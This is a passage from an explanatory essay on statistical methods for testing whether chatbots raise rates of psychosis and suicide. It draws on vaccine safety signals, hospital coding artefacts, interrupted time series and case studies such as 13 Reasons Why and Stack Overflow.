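| Females 16–17 | 0.42 | 10.98 | 26 |
| Females 50–64 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

Across all ages, both sexes and both mRNA vaccines, only about 3.8 cases of myocarditis per million doses were reported within a week of vaccination. The danger to young men became obvious once researchers looked at them separately. Any effect of chatbots on psychosis may be just as concentrated, for instance in young adults with a family history of the illness.

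The ratio in the last row, for women over 50, is probably low because doctors failed to report some cases of myocarditis, or because the insurance codes used for the expected number were looser than the case definition. The vaccine is unlikely to have halved their risk. A ratio below 1 in voluntary reports is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Publicity can push the ratio the other way by prompting people to report. The US authorities guarded against this by checking health records, which don't depend on anyone choosing to report. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that in those records, the risk of myocarditis was higher in the 7 days after a dose than 22 to 42 days after the second dose, particularly among younger males.

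### What vaccines have that chatbots lack

A vaccination has a recorded date, but heavy chatbot use can build up over months with no obvious start. OpenAI knows who used ChatGPT and when, and hospitals know who became psychotic, but no registry links their records.

The short risk window helped even more. Among boys of 16 and 17, the vaccine added about 104 cases of myocarditis per million second doses, when only 1.34 would have been expected by coincidence in the one-week window. With a one-year window, the expected number would have been about 70, and the ratio of observed to expected cases would have fallen from 79 to 2.5. If the vaccine had been less dangerous, the excess would have been too small to distinguish from uncertainty about the background rate. A short window doesn't help in the same way with people who talk to a chatbot every day, because they are always in the risk window.

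Even for vaccines, comparing observed with expected cases often gives disappointing results. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, who mostly work for vaccine manufacturers, report in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (2025) that the method uncovered no new safety concerns during the pandemic, although it was useful for checking suspicions that had arisen in other ways. One regulator asked a company to include sepsis when searching for a rare inflammatory syndrome. The syndrome affects 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000, so the result was meaningless. Studies of "AI psychosis" could make the same mistake, because the label covers everything from a passing odd belief to full mania, and the background rate depends on which of these a researcher counts.

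Estimates of background rates also vary widely between databases. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest* compared health databases covering 126 million people in eight countries and found yearly rates of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, ranging from 387 to 1,443 per 100,000 people. If rates of psychosis vary as much, a chatbot could double its users' risk and their rate could still fall within the range of background estimates.

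The number of cases expected by coincidence also depends on which years are used to calculate the background rate. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a study of a new vaccine in Scotland, considered three background periods because Covid-19 might have changed the usual rates. Researchers studying ChatGPT face the same choice, since the years just before its launch were pandemic years.

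### Comparing people with themselves

A *self-controlled* design needs no outside background rate. Researchers study only people who have had the harm and ask whether it occurred at a higher rate while they were exposed than while they were not. Anything about a person that stays the same, such as genes, sex or childhood, cancels out.

Suppose 200 people had a first psychotic episode during one year, and each of them used a chatbot heavily for eight weeks of that year. If the use made no difference, we would expect about 31 of the episodes (8/52 of 200) to fall in those weeks. If 60 did, the rate would be 7.5 episodes a week during heavy use (60/8) and 3.2 a week otherwise (140/44), a ratio of about 2.4.

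*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, an Italian study, compared patients with other people and with themselves at other times. In the first comparison, the odds of the syndrome were 3.8 times higher in the six weeks after vaccination. In the second, the risk was 2.1 times higher. Both estimates are imprecise, so chance could explain the gap, but we would also expect a lower second estimate if vaccinated people differed from others in ways the first comparison missed.

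Things that change over time don't cancel out. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of the 2009 swine flu vaccines in seven European countries, found a ratio of 3.5 at first and 2.0 after adjusting for calendar time. Infections that can trigger the syndrome circulate in the same months that people get vaccinated. Similarly, a break-up or a run of sleepless nights could increase both a person's chatbot use and their risk of illness in the same weeks.

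The most serious problem is reverse causation. Early psychosis can keep people awake, isolate them and fill them with urgent ideas they want to discuss, all of which may lead them to a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot in the example is harmless, but 35 of the 200 people began their eight weeks of heavy use because symptoms had already started, and doctors diagnosed them before the eight weeks ended. About 25 of the other 165 would be diagnosed during heavy use by coincidence. The total would be 60 and the ratio again 2.4.

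Vaccine studies mostly avoid this problem because people don't seek a flu jab when they notice early nerve symptoms. A chatbot study could reduce it by dating each illness from the first symptoms that relatives noticed, rather than from hospital admission. It could also check the risk in the weeks just before heavy use began. If the risk was already high then, the illness was probably driving the use. Neither remedy is complete, since relatives may notice symptoms late. The standard design also fails for suicide, because it uses the person's time after the harm as part of the comparison and assumes that the harm doesn't cut that time short.

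### What OpenAI's figures can be compared with

The largest numbers in this debate come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied these shares by 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, used 900 million users and also converted the shares of messages into totals, but those totals are ten times too high. For example, 0.01% of 2.4 billion messages is 240,000, not 2.4 million.

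These totals count people whose messages set off a detector, not observed or expected harms. OpenAI warned that the detector produces false positives, as any test for something rare will. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 users are psychotic or manic, and that the detector catches them all but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the rest. It would flag 70 people in every 100,000, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, but 50 of them would be neither psychotic nor manic. The detector can also miss people who are very ill but type nothing that shows it.

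Comparing OpenAI's weekly suicide figure with yearly surveys can give very different answers, depending on whether the same users are flagged each week. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 4.6 million US adults, about 1.7%, planned a suicide attempt in 2024. OpenAI's weekly figure is 0.15%, so if the same users were flagged every week, ChatGPT users would look about one-eleventh as likely to be suicidal as other people. If different users were flagged every week, 52 × 0.15% = 7.8% of them would be flagged over a year, and they would look more than four times as likely.

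The true yearly share is between 0.15% and 7.8%, depending on how many weeks each person appears in. If the average was between four and five weeks, the share among ChatGPT users would match the survey's. Even if they matched, the two figures would measure different things. The survey asks American adults a direct question, while OpenAI's figure covers users worldwide, including teenagers, and depends on what they choose to type.

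Vanderbilt's share of hospital patients is no better as a yardstick, since OpenAI's detector doesn't require a diagnosis.

A proper background rate for OpenAI's figures would be the share of similar people who don't use ChatGPT but would set off the same detector in the same week. Nobody can measure that, because the detector only works on conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI could still compare its own users from one month to the next, but it has said its tools will change and later measurements may not be directly comparable with the current figures.

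## Is there a real rise to explain?

Statistics on a harm include only the cases that somebody noticed, classified and reported. The count can grow because the harm is growing, or because people have become better at finding and recording it, in which case there may be no real rise to explain.

*To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?* (Corredor-Waldron and Currie, 2023) gives examples of diagnoses rising because of changes in screening or reporting. In the mid-2000s, South Carolina moved children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer families, into plans that were penalised for low screening rates. Check-ups and screenings increased, and so did diagnoses of depression and ADHD. Counties switched at different times, so a sudden change in the children's health is an unlikely explanation.

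People can also become more willing to report an illness. Researchers who compared survey answers with medical records found that people failed to mention a mental health diagnosis 36% of the time. If growing openness cut that to 18%, the survey would show 28% more illness (82 people reporting it for every 64 before), even though the number of ill people had not changed. Greater awareness among doctors can similarly increase the number of cases they record, as Østergaard suspected of the Danish notes about chatbots.

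### Teenagers in New Jersey hospitals

Corredor-Waldron and Currie examined the records of all hospital stays and emergency department visits in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019 for children aged 10 to 18, excluding pregnancy and childbirth. They picked out the visits with a suicide-related code, a category that covers self-injury and attempted suicide as well as *suicidal ideation*, which means thoughts of suicide. The rate of these visits rose 50% in four years, from 50.3 per 10,000 teenagers in 2014–15 to 75.6 in 2018–19.

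Of the 25.3 extra visits, 24.9 were for suicidal ideation. Visits for self-injury and attempted suicide stayed roughly flat over the whole period, and suicides showed no clear trend. Most of the increase came from patients whose main diagnosis was another mental disorder, such as depression, and whose doctors had added suicidal ideation as a secondary diagnosis.

American hospitals label each diagnosis with a code from the International Classification of Diseases, and in October 2015 they switched to a new edition. Under its instructions, they could not list suicidal ideation alongside a main diagnosis of a mental disorder. The bodies in charge soon decided this was a mistake, and from October 2016 they instructed clinicians to record it. Hospitals had a reason to comply, because a case with more secondary diagnoses often brings a higher payment.

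Because these dates are a year apart, a jump caused by the new edition should appear in 2016, and one caused by the reversed instruction in 2017. Corredor-Waldron and Currie compared teenagers whose main diagnosis was a mental disorder with other teenage patients, adjusting for age, sex, race, insurance, neighbourhood and hospital. They found no significant change in 2016 and a large jump in 2017. By 2018, secondary diagnoses of suicidal ideation had risen by 57.5% among patients with mood disorders and had doubled among those with other mental disorders. Self-harm in the same patients did not rise significantly.

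Hospitals with psychiatric units, whose staff were best placed to follow the new instruction, increased their use of the code faster than other hospitals. Use did not rise among uninsured patients, for whom detailed coding earns a hospital little, although there were few of these patients. The year when the rules barred the combination of codes fits the coding explanation less well, because use levelled off when it should have collapsed. Hospitals can't have followed the first instruction very strictly.

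The evidence that screening caused an earlier, smaller rise after 2011 is weaker. In August 2011 new federal guidelines recommended yearly depression screening for women and for girls aged 12 and over, and insurers soon had to cover it without charge. Until then, mental health visits by boys and girls had followed similar trends. Afterwards girls' visits rose relative to boys', and by 2013 the gap between girls and boys in the share of visits with a suicidal ideation diagnosis had grown from 0.22 to 0.47 percentage points. Some of the widening came from girls who visited repeatedly. Counting only each child's first visit of the year reduced the estimated widening by about 40%.

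Screening would produce this pattern, but so would a new cause of distress that affected girls more than boys. Many critics of social media believe it was such a cause, and they date its effects to about the same time. Comparing girls with boys therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations. The flat trend in self-harm favours screening, though that series combines both sexes and could hide a rise among girls if boys' visits fell.

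The coding effect probably wasn't confined to New Jersey. In national figures that combine suicidal ideation with attempts, incidents among 15- to 19-year-olds grew by 6.6% a year from 2014 to 2016, then by 28.7% from 2016 to 2017.

### What deaths showed

Deaths are a good check on softer measures such as hospital visits, because changing a billing code doesn't create a death. They show that teenage suicide did rise in the United States as a whole, though researchers still dispute the cause. The suicide rate at ages 15 to 19 fell from 8 per 100,000 in 2000 to 6.7 in 2007, then rose to 11.8 by 2017. At ages 10 to 14 it fell from 1.5 to 0.9, then rose to 2.5. But hospital visits also rose steeply in New Jersey, where teenage suicides hardly changed.

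Death records can also mislead, because a coroner or medical examiner must decide whether an overdose or a gunshot was intentional, and these judgements can shift over time. An earlier study found that gun deaths recorded as accidental fell among young people as recorded suicides rose, although there were too few of these accidental deaths to explain the whole increase.

The number of deaths also depends on how lethal the available methods are. Corredor-Waldron and Currie suggest that New Jersey's strict gun laws are one reason its suicides didn't follow the national trend. If so, a state with few guns could have a real rise in attempts but little change in deaths, so their argument relies heavily on the flat figures for self-harm.

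Deaths are also rare. New Jersey's rate in 2014 was 2.9 per 100,000, or about 30 deaths among its roughly one million children of these ages, and chance alone could raise or lower that number by ten. A rise as large as the national one would have been visible, but a 20% rise might not have been.

### What has happened since ChatGPT's release

The main American figures on suicide have mostly fallen or stayed flat since late 2022.

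| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides per 100,000 people, age-adjusted | 14.3 | 14.1 | 13.7 | – |
| Suicides | 49,476 | 49,316 | 48,824 | 48,789 |
| Suspected suicide attempts, ages 12–17 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| Suspected suicide attempts, ages 18–25 | 33.9 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| Suspected suicide attempts, ages 65 and over | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

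The attempt figures are rates per 10,000 emergency department visits for any reason. The 2022 suicide rate was the highest since 1941 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024*, 2025), so some decline from it is unsurprising. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* lists the national 988 crisis line and growing distance from the pandemic as possible reasons for the decline. The 2025 count, from *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), is provisional. Final counts tend to be slightly higher, so the fall of 35 deaths from 2024 to 2025 is not evidence of a real decline.

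Suicide among young people was rising long before 2022. The rate at ages 10 to 24 rose by 62% from 2007 to 2021 but had come down by 2023, according to *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, a CDC note. Axios' *Young adult suicide rates are rising almost nationwide* (2025) reports that the rate at ages 18 to 27 rose from 13.8 per 100,000 in 2014 to 16.4 in 2024, but comparing two years a decade apart can't show whether any of the rise came after 2022. At ages 25 to 34, which overlap with that group, suicides fell significantly in 2024.

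*Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from more than 3,000 emergency departments, reports a 20.8% decline in suspected attempts at ages 12 to 17 between 2021 and 2025. Most of the decline came between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and the decline from 2022 to 2025 was only about 5%.

From 2024 to 2025, the share of emergency visits at the same ages that were for suspected attempts grew by nearly 8%, an apparent reversal of the earlier trend. Most of that growth came from a fall of about 5% in teenagers' emergency visits for all reasons. The average number of visits for suspected attempts rose only about 2%, from 3,225 to 3,295 a month.

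Surveys suggest that teenage depression has fallen, as the suicide figures have. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a yearly federal survey, found that about 20% of 12- to 17-year-olds had a major depressive episode in 2022, compared with about 15% in 2024. Changes in hospital coding can't affect these answers, but changes in how candid teenagers are could.

National figures are least helpful for psychosis, the harm in the most striking chatbot cases. *Mental Health Disorder Trends in Denmark* (Momen, Beck and colleagues, 2025) followed 5.9 million people in national registers from 2004 to 2021. New diagnoses of schizophrenia rose sharply among young women and did not change among men. The researchers name diagnostic practice and the capacity of the health service as possible contributors. The data end a year before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show a chatbot effect, but they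 do show that diagnoses among young women were already rising. A continued rise after 2022 would not by itself be evidence that chatbots contributed.

In more recent Danish figures, which cover psychiatric illness in general, the number of people with psychiatric hospital stays rose from 159,700 in 2017 to 181,700 in 2025, according to B.T.'s *Flere børn får psykiatriske sygehusophold* (2026). Two-thirds of the increase was among under-18s, and the number of adults grew by only 5.5%. The director of a Danish mental health charity suggested that the overall number rose because more people were getting access to help and many were becoming more ill while they waited for it.

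### What a falling total can rule out

Chatbots can be causing suicides even if the suicide rate falls as their use grows, provided that other influences lower the rate by more than chatbots raise it. Suppose that half of the population used chatbots in 2024, which is a generous estimate, and that use doubled a person's risk. By the formula for the attributable fraction, chatbots would then account for a third of all suicides. Without them, the 2024 rate would have been about 9.1 per 100,000, so the background rate would have had to fall by 36% in two years. No fall like that has happened in recent decades, so an average effect of that size is very unlikely.

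A 10% increase in users' risk is much harder to rule out. It would require the background rate to have fallen by 9%, from 14.3 to about 13.0. That would be steep compared with the 5% drop between 2018 and 2020, but it is possible.

Harm to a small group, like that from the imagined companion app, would not show up in the national suicide total. Chance alone can raise or lower that total by more than 400 deaths, which would hide 200 suicides a year caused by chatbots. The total also reflects only the net effect, so if chatbots prevented 200 other suicides, even perfect data would show no change.

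Suspected attempts rose slightly among people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots least, and stayed flat among those aged 18 to 25, among whom use is much more common. A large harmful effect would produce the opposite pattern, but young and old people differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence against one.

### Software flaws that AI finds

In computer security, AI has produced a large rise in a recorded harm, mostly by finding problems that already existed. Public catalogues give each known software security flaw an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers, a VulnCheck researcher, attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search code. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the flaws counted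 in 2026, or about 1.4%.

The number of reported software flaws measures discovery more than damage. Microsoft's monthly security releases averaged about 100 flaws before June 2026, but the October release contained 1,415. Attackers had exploited one of those 1,415, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

A stable percentage would not be reassuring by itself, though. If the number of flaws doubles and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, they exploit twice as many. The share has fallen, but the number has risen. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's total. The 1,363 for 2026 is already 54% higher. VulnCheck had counted only 495 by the end of June, so either attackers sped up sharply after that or the November figure uses a broader definition. Hinton reports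 a smaller increase, 37%, in the US government's list of exploited flaws, over a period in which published flaws rose by 105%. Attacks have probably become more common, but by much less than the raw count suggests.

Even the number of exploited flaws depends on who keeps records. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links the growth in that number since 2024 to a few companies that began assigning CVEs to large numbers of WordPress plugin flaws. Garrity also warns that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, so nobody yet knows how dangerous the flaws found in 2026 will prove.

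### Checks for an artefact

The most useful check is to compare measures that different people record for different purposes. Coroners certify deaths, hospitals code visits for payment, and teenagers fill in surveys, so a single change in practice is unlikely to affect all three. If more teenagers were becoming suicidal, all three should rise, though not necessarily by the same amount. In New Jersey, only one category of hospital code rose steeply.

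A second check is whether severe outcomes rise along with mild ones, because doctors and families rarely overlook a death or a long hospital stay, whatever the current level of awareness. But this check can wrongly clear a product that does real harm. If a chatbot gave thousands of people odd beliefs for a few weeks but put hardly any of them in hospital, severe outcomes would barely rise.

Researchers should also check whether the rise begins on the date of a change in recording, and whether it is largest where the change had the most force, as it was in the New Jersey hospitals with psychiatric units. Statistical tests can detect a break in a trend, but a break on the right date doesn't prove that the change in recording caused the rise, because other things happen on the same date. In 2013, for example, a new edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses lowered the thresholds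 for some anxiety disorders and widened the definition of depression to include bereaved people. Smartphones were spreading among teenagers at the same time, so the timing of a rise in diagnoses around then fits either explanation.

Hospitals have no code for "AI psychosis" but may soon get one. The number of recorded cases would then jump from zero, even though some of those patients would previously have received another label, such as brief psychotic disorder. To see whether psychosis had become more common, researchers would need to track the total number of first psychotic episodes under any label.

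## What can a before-and-after comparison show?

If a harm was already growing, its average will be higher after any date than before it, including the date of a product's launch. Comparing the two averages is therefore weak evidence that the product caused the rise. An *interrupted time series* instead extends the harm's earlier trend past a dated event and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. The extended trend serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the event.

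*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the design with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. It uses 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, and plots each month's admission rate as a dot. A solid line runs through the dots before the ban, and a dashed line continues it at the same slope afterwards. Most of the later dots lie below the dashed line. The fitted model estimates a drop of about 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 14%).

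### The equation

The standard model fits a line to each side of the event:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since event

Y is the level of the harm in a given month. *Time* counts months from the start of the data. *After* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. *Time since event* is 0 until the event and then counts the months that follow. The regression estimates four numbers:

- b0 is the level at the start.
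- b1 is the monthly change before the event, which is the background trend.
- b2 is the sudden jump or drop at the event.
- b3 is the change in slope afterwards.

Suppose a city's psychosis admissions start at 100 a month and grow by 0.5 a month. A chatbot launches in month 24, admissions jump by 10, and they then grow by 1.5 a month. So b0 is 100, b1 is 0.5, b2 is 10 and b3 is 1. Six months after the launch, the old trend would have reached 115. The actual figure is 115 + 10 + 6 = 131, so the estimated effect is 16 admissions a month. That estimate grows by one every month, so anyone who quotes a figure for the chatbot's effect has to say which month it refers to.

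The last term is easy to get wrong. The tutorial originally multiplied b3 by the time since the start of the study, which a 2020 corrigendum by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini corrected. With the original equation, the same admissions would give a b2 of −14, and a reader who took b2 as the sudden change would report a fall of 14 instead of a rise of 10.

Researchers should decide what kind of change to look for before they see the results. An event might cause a jump, a change of slope, a delayed effect or a temporary one, and a researcher who tries them all will sometimes find one that fits by chance. Lopez Bernal and colleagues looked for an immediate drop because the short-term heart risks of breathing smoke fade quickly. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome to study, since it appears after a long and variable delay.

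### Seasons, neighbouring months and the shape of the trend

Many harms vary with the time of year. Youth suicides in the United States, for example, are most common in spring and autumn and least common in summer, so researchers whose "after" period was a single spring could mistake the usual peak for an effect of the product. Researchers adjust for this by adding terms for the time of year to their statistical models. In the Italian data, the adjustment hardly changed the result.

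*Autocorrelation* means that neighbouring months resemble each other. A bad month often follows a bad month because the cause of the first, such as a recession, is still going on. Forty-eight such months contain less information than 48 independent ones, but a simple regression treats them as independent and reports too small a margin of error. With 24 months on each side of an event and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months, the true standard error of b2 is about one and a half times the reported one. The regression will then find a "significant" jump about one time in five when nothing has happened, instead of the intended one in twenty.

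Better methods allow for the correlation but are less reliable with short series. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* reports simulations with the same correlation of 0.5. A step of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to matter, came out as significant in 17% of series with 40 time points and 8% of those with 100.

The shape of the background trend can matter more than either of these. Suppose a harm's yearly rate goes 10, 11, 13, 16 and then, after a product launches, 20. A straight line fitted to the first four years predicts 17.5 for the fifth, so the product seems to have added 2.5. But the yearly increases before the launch were 1, 2 and 3, and a curve that continues this pattern predicts 20, so the product seems to have added nothing. Four data points aren't enough to tell which prediction is right, and with real data even forty often aren't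 enough.

### Other events on the same date

Even a perfect forecast of the old trend can't separate the product's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a programme in which respected doctors urged colleagues to use better drugs for heart attacks. Use of the better drugs rose, which looked like success, but it also rose in hospitals outside the programme.

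The figures from those outside hospitals were a *control series*, meaning a second set of figures that the event should not have affected but other influences probably would have. A control series can come from a different group of people or measure a different outcome in the same people. One method is to subtract it from the main series month by month and fit the equation to the difference. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested several methods on simulated data and found this one among the most reliable, especially when they also let the trend curve. They also found that statistical tests often miss differences between the two series' paths before the event, so passing such a test is only weak evidence that the paths were similar.

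A before-and-after comparison without a control group can get even the direction of an effect wrong. In *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, Baicker and Svoronos (2019) checked this method against a randomised trial in Oregon, which compared people who received public health insurance with a randomly chosen control group. The trial showed that insurance substantially increased visits to emergency departments. An interrupted time series using only the insured people showed a large reduction, and the usual statistical corrections didn't fix the error. One possible explanation is that people seek insurance when they are unwell, so their visits would have fallen anyway as they recovered. A study that followed only a chatbot's users could go wrong in the same way if people turn to chatbots at their worst moments.

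The design sometimes does better. Baicker and Svoronos also describe an earlier set of comparisons with nine randomised trials of changes in health care. The design's results broadly agreed with the trial's in eight cases, and in the ninth, adding a comparison group brought them into line.

### The release of *13 Reasons Why*

The best test case for a media product is the television drama *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenage girl's suicide. Netflix released all 13 episodes on 31 March 2017. Suicide prevention groups objected because vulnerable viewers sometimes imitate a suicide they have seen portrayed, an effect known as contagion. The release suits a before-and-after comparison because it had an exact date, a young audience and a short burst of attention. Social media posts about the series peaked in April and had almost stopped by the end of June.

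Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, analysed monthly suicides in the United States from 2013 to 2017. After allowing for season and an existing upward trend, they found that suicides at ages 10 to 17 jumped 29% in April 2017 (95% interval 9% to 53%). Adult suicides showed no significant jump, and neither did homicides, the control series. A separate forecast from the months before the trailer appeared suggested 195 extra deaths between April and December.

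The interval given for the 195 deaths, 168 to 222, is much too narrow. It was calculated as if 195 were a simple count, but 195 is the difference between about 1,346 actual deaths and about 1,151 expected ones. Chance alone would move the actual count by about 37 in either direction, so the interval should span at least about 120 to 270, even if the forecast were exactly right.

Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), used a longer run of data, starting in 1999, and a model that allows for autocorrelation. They found 94 extra suicides among people aged 10 to 19 from April to June, a rise of 13% (95% interval 5% to 21%), and no significant excess at older ages.

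The two studies disagree less than they appear to about who was affected. Bridge and colleagues expected the series to affect girls most, because its main character is a girl, but found a significant jump only among boys. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found a larger proportional rise among girls (22%) than among boys (12%). But Bridge and colleagues' estimate for girls was a 15% rise, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 50% rise, which is too wide to show that girls were unaffected.

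Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, then reanalysed the data for ages 10 to 17, removing the long-term trend and autocorrelation before testing for an effect. Boys' suicides still rose in April, by about 0.17 per 100,000, or more than a third of their usual monthly rate. But they did not rise significantly over the three months after the release, and April was no worse than March, before anyone could watch the show. Among girls, he found a small rise in April that could easily be chance, and no rise in March.

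| | Bridge and colleagues | Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | Romer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 10–17 | 10–19 | 10–17 |
| Background trend | Steady growth | Updated from month to month | Curve for boys, straight line for girls |
| April 2017 | 29% jump | 15% rise | Rise for boys, no larger than March's |
| Later estimate | 195 extra deaths, April to December | 94 extra deaths, April to June | No significant rise, April to June |

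The results differed mostly because of the assumed shape of the background trend. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also allowed for autocorrelation and still found an effect. Romer points out in his response to his critics, *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), that the estimate of 195 extra deaths rests on a method that projects trends in a straight line. Suicides among boys were rising at an accelerating rate, so a straight line would predict too few deaths for 2017, and analysts would attribute the rest to the Netflix series. Romer used a curve, which includes those deaths in the background trend.

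Romer's method has the opposite weakness. He fitted his curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series did cause deaths from April to December, those deaths would pull the curve upwards, and removing the trend would remove part of the effect. Fitting the curve only to the earlier months would avoid this, but a curve quickly becomes unreliable when extended beyond its data.

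The rise in March is harder for Bridge and colleagues to explain. Their *Formal Comment* (2020) replies that Netflix was advertising the series to young people throughout March, that Romer did confirm the rise in April, and that he ignored the seasons. Romer answers that an advertisement is unlikely to do as much harm as the series itself, and that online searches about suicide showed no noticeable increase until April. He adds that seasonality would, if anything, have made a spring effect look larger, because youth suicides usually peak in spring. Romer's argument is stronger. If boys' suicides were already unusually high in March, the most likely explanation is that something other than the series was raising them.

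The homicide figures would reflect an event that raised violent deaths in general, but they can't rule out one that affected only suicide. Weekly figures might show whether the March rise had faded before the release, as Romer suggests.

The series may still have caused some deaths. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* judged the study by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues to be at moderate risk of bias, and rated no study of suicide deaths better. But even the study's April result depends on the method of analysis. When the researchers analysed the square root of the monthly counts to make them less lopsided, the April rise was no longer significant for boys or girls separately, although the three-month rise was. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a later review of 27 studies of the series, found the studies' methods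 too limited to support a causal conclusion.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

A before-and-after comparison works much better for some effects of ChatGPT than for suicide. One example is its effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT has no need to post the question, so any effect should appear within weeks. The site records every post, and programmers were among the first people to use chatbots heavily. Several studies have found a marked decline in visits and posts after ChatGPT's release.

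Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, examined which users changed their behaviour. They fitted the standard equation to weekly data from one year before the release to one year after, covering 1.8 million questions and 2.5 million answers. They classed people who had mostly asked questions in the first year as "consumers" and those who had mostly answered them as "producers". At the release, consumers' questions dropped by 0.054 per user, about 3% of the starting level of 1.64, and then declined further. Producers' answers dropped by about 0.22 per user from a starting level of 3.76, while consumers' answers jumped by 0.175 per user.

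The average in the last result rose because most of the consumers who left had written few answers. Kim and colleagues' breakdown shows that the number who answered anything fell from 7,308 in the first year to 3,413 in the second. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that consumers as a group became more helpful.

Sorting people in this way can also create a break even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of the "consumers" had simply asked more questions than usual that year, and would have drifted back towards a more even mix the next year anyway, as would some of the "producers" from the other side. Because the sorting period ended on the day of ChatGPT's release, this drift would begin on exactly that date. Repeating the analysis with a false release date a year earlier would show how much of the pattern the drift explains.

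Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content on 5 December 2022, in the first week after ChatGPT's release. Weekly data can't separate the effects of the ban from those of the release, and Kim and colleagues accept that the ban may have affected participation. The ban could explain why people posted fewer answers, but it doesn't explain the drop in questions well, since few people need a chatbot to write a question. The drop in questions is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT itself changed the site.

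### Using ChatGPT's release to study suicide

The same design is much harder to apply to suicide. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but most people didn't start using it that week. Over three years later, about half of American adults used a chatbot of any kind. A harm that rose with use would therefore build up slowly, so we should expect a gradual change of slope (b3), which can also have many other causes, rather than a visible jump at the release (b2).

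Two other changes were under way in late 2022: the 988 crisis line, which had opened in July, and the recovery from the pandemic. If the crisis line prevented more suicides as more people learned of it and used it, its effect would also be gradual and would hide some or all of any harm from chatbots. The comparison also depends on extending the earlier trend, which the pandemic had disrupted.

As with background rates, the result depends heavily on the choice of years. The suicide rate rose from 13.5 per 100,000 in 2020 to 14.3 in 2022. A line through those two points would reach 15.1 in 2024, when the actual rate was 13.7. If that line showed what would have happened without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT prevented nearly 5,000 suicides in 2024. But the rate had fallen by about 5% between 2018 and 2020, so a line that starts in 2018 is nearly flat, and most of the apparent benefit disappears. Neither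 line is a sensible counterfactual, because the pandemic changed the trend in the middle of the data.

A control series would help with some of this. A country that opened no new crisis line in 2022 could serve as a control for the crisis line but not for ChatGPT, because its people started using ChatGPT at about the same time as Americans. Older Americans use chatbots less, but the pandemic affected them differently from the young.

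### How large would a rise have to be?

Suppose chance were the only obstacle. About 4,100 Americans die by suicide each month. If the deaths are independent, the monthly total will vary by about 64, the square root of 4,100. With 24 months of data on each side of an event, how large must a sudden rise be for a before-and-after comparison to reliably find it?

The estimate of the jump, b2, is the gap between two fitted lines in the first month after the event. A line fitted to *n* months is least certain far from its middle. At a distance of *d* months from the middle, its standard error is

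64 × √(1/n + d²/S), where S = n(n² − 1)/12

For 24 months, S is 1,150. The middle of the later period is 11.5 months from the month in question, so *d* is 11.5 and the standard error for that period's line is 25 deaths. The earlier period's line has to be extended one month beyond its data, so *d* is 12.5 and the standard error is 27 deaths. The combined standard error is the square root of 25² + 27², or about 37 deaths.

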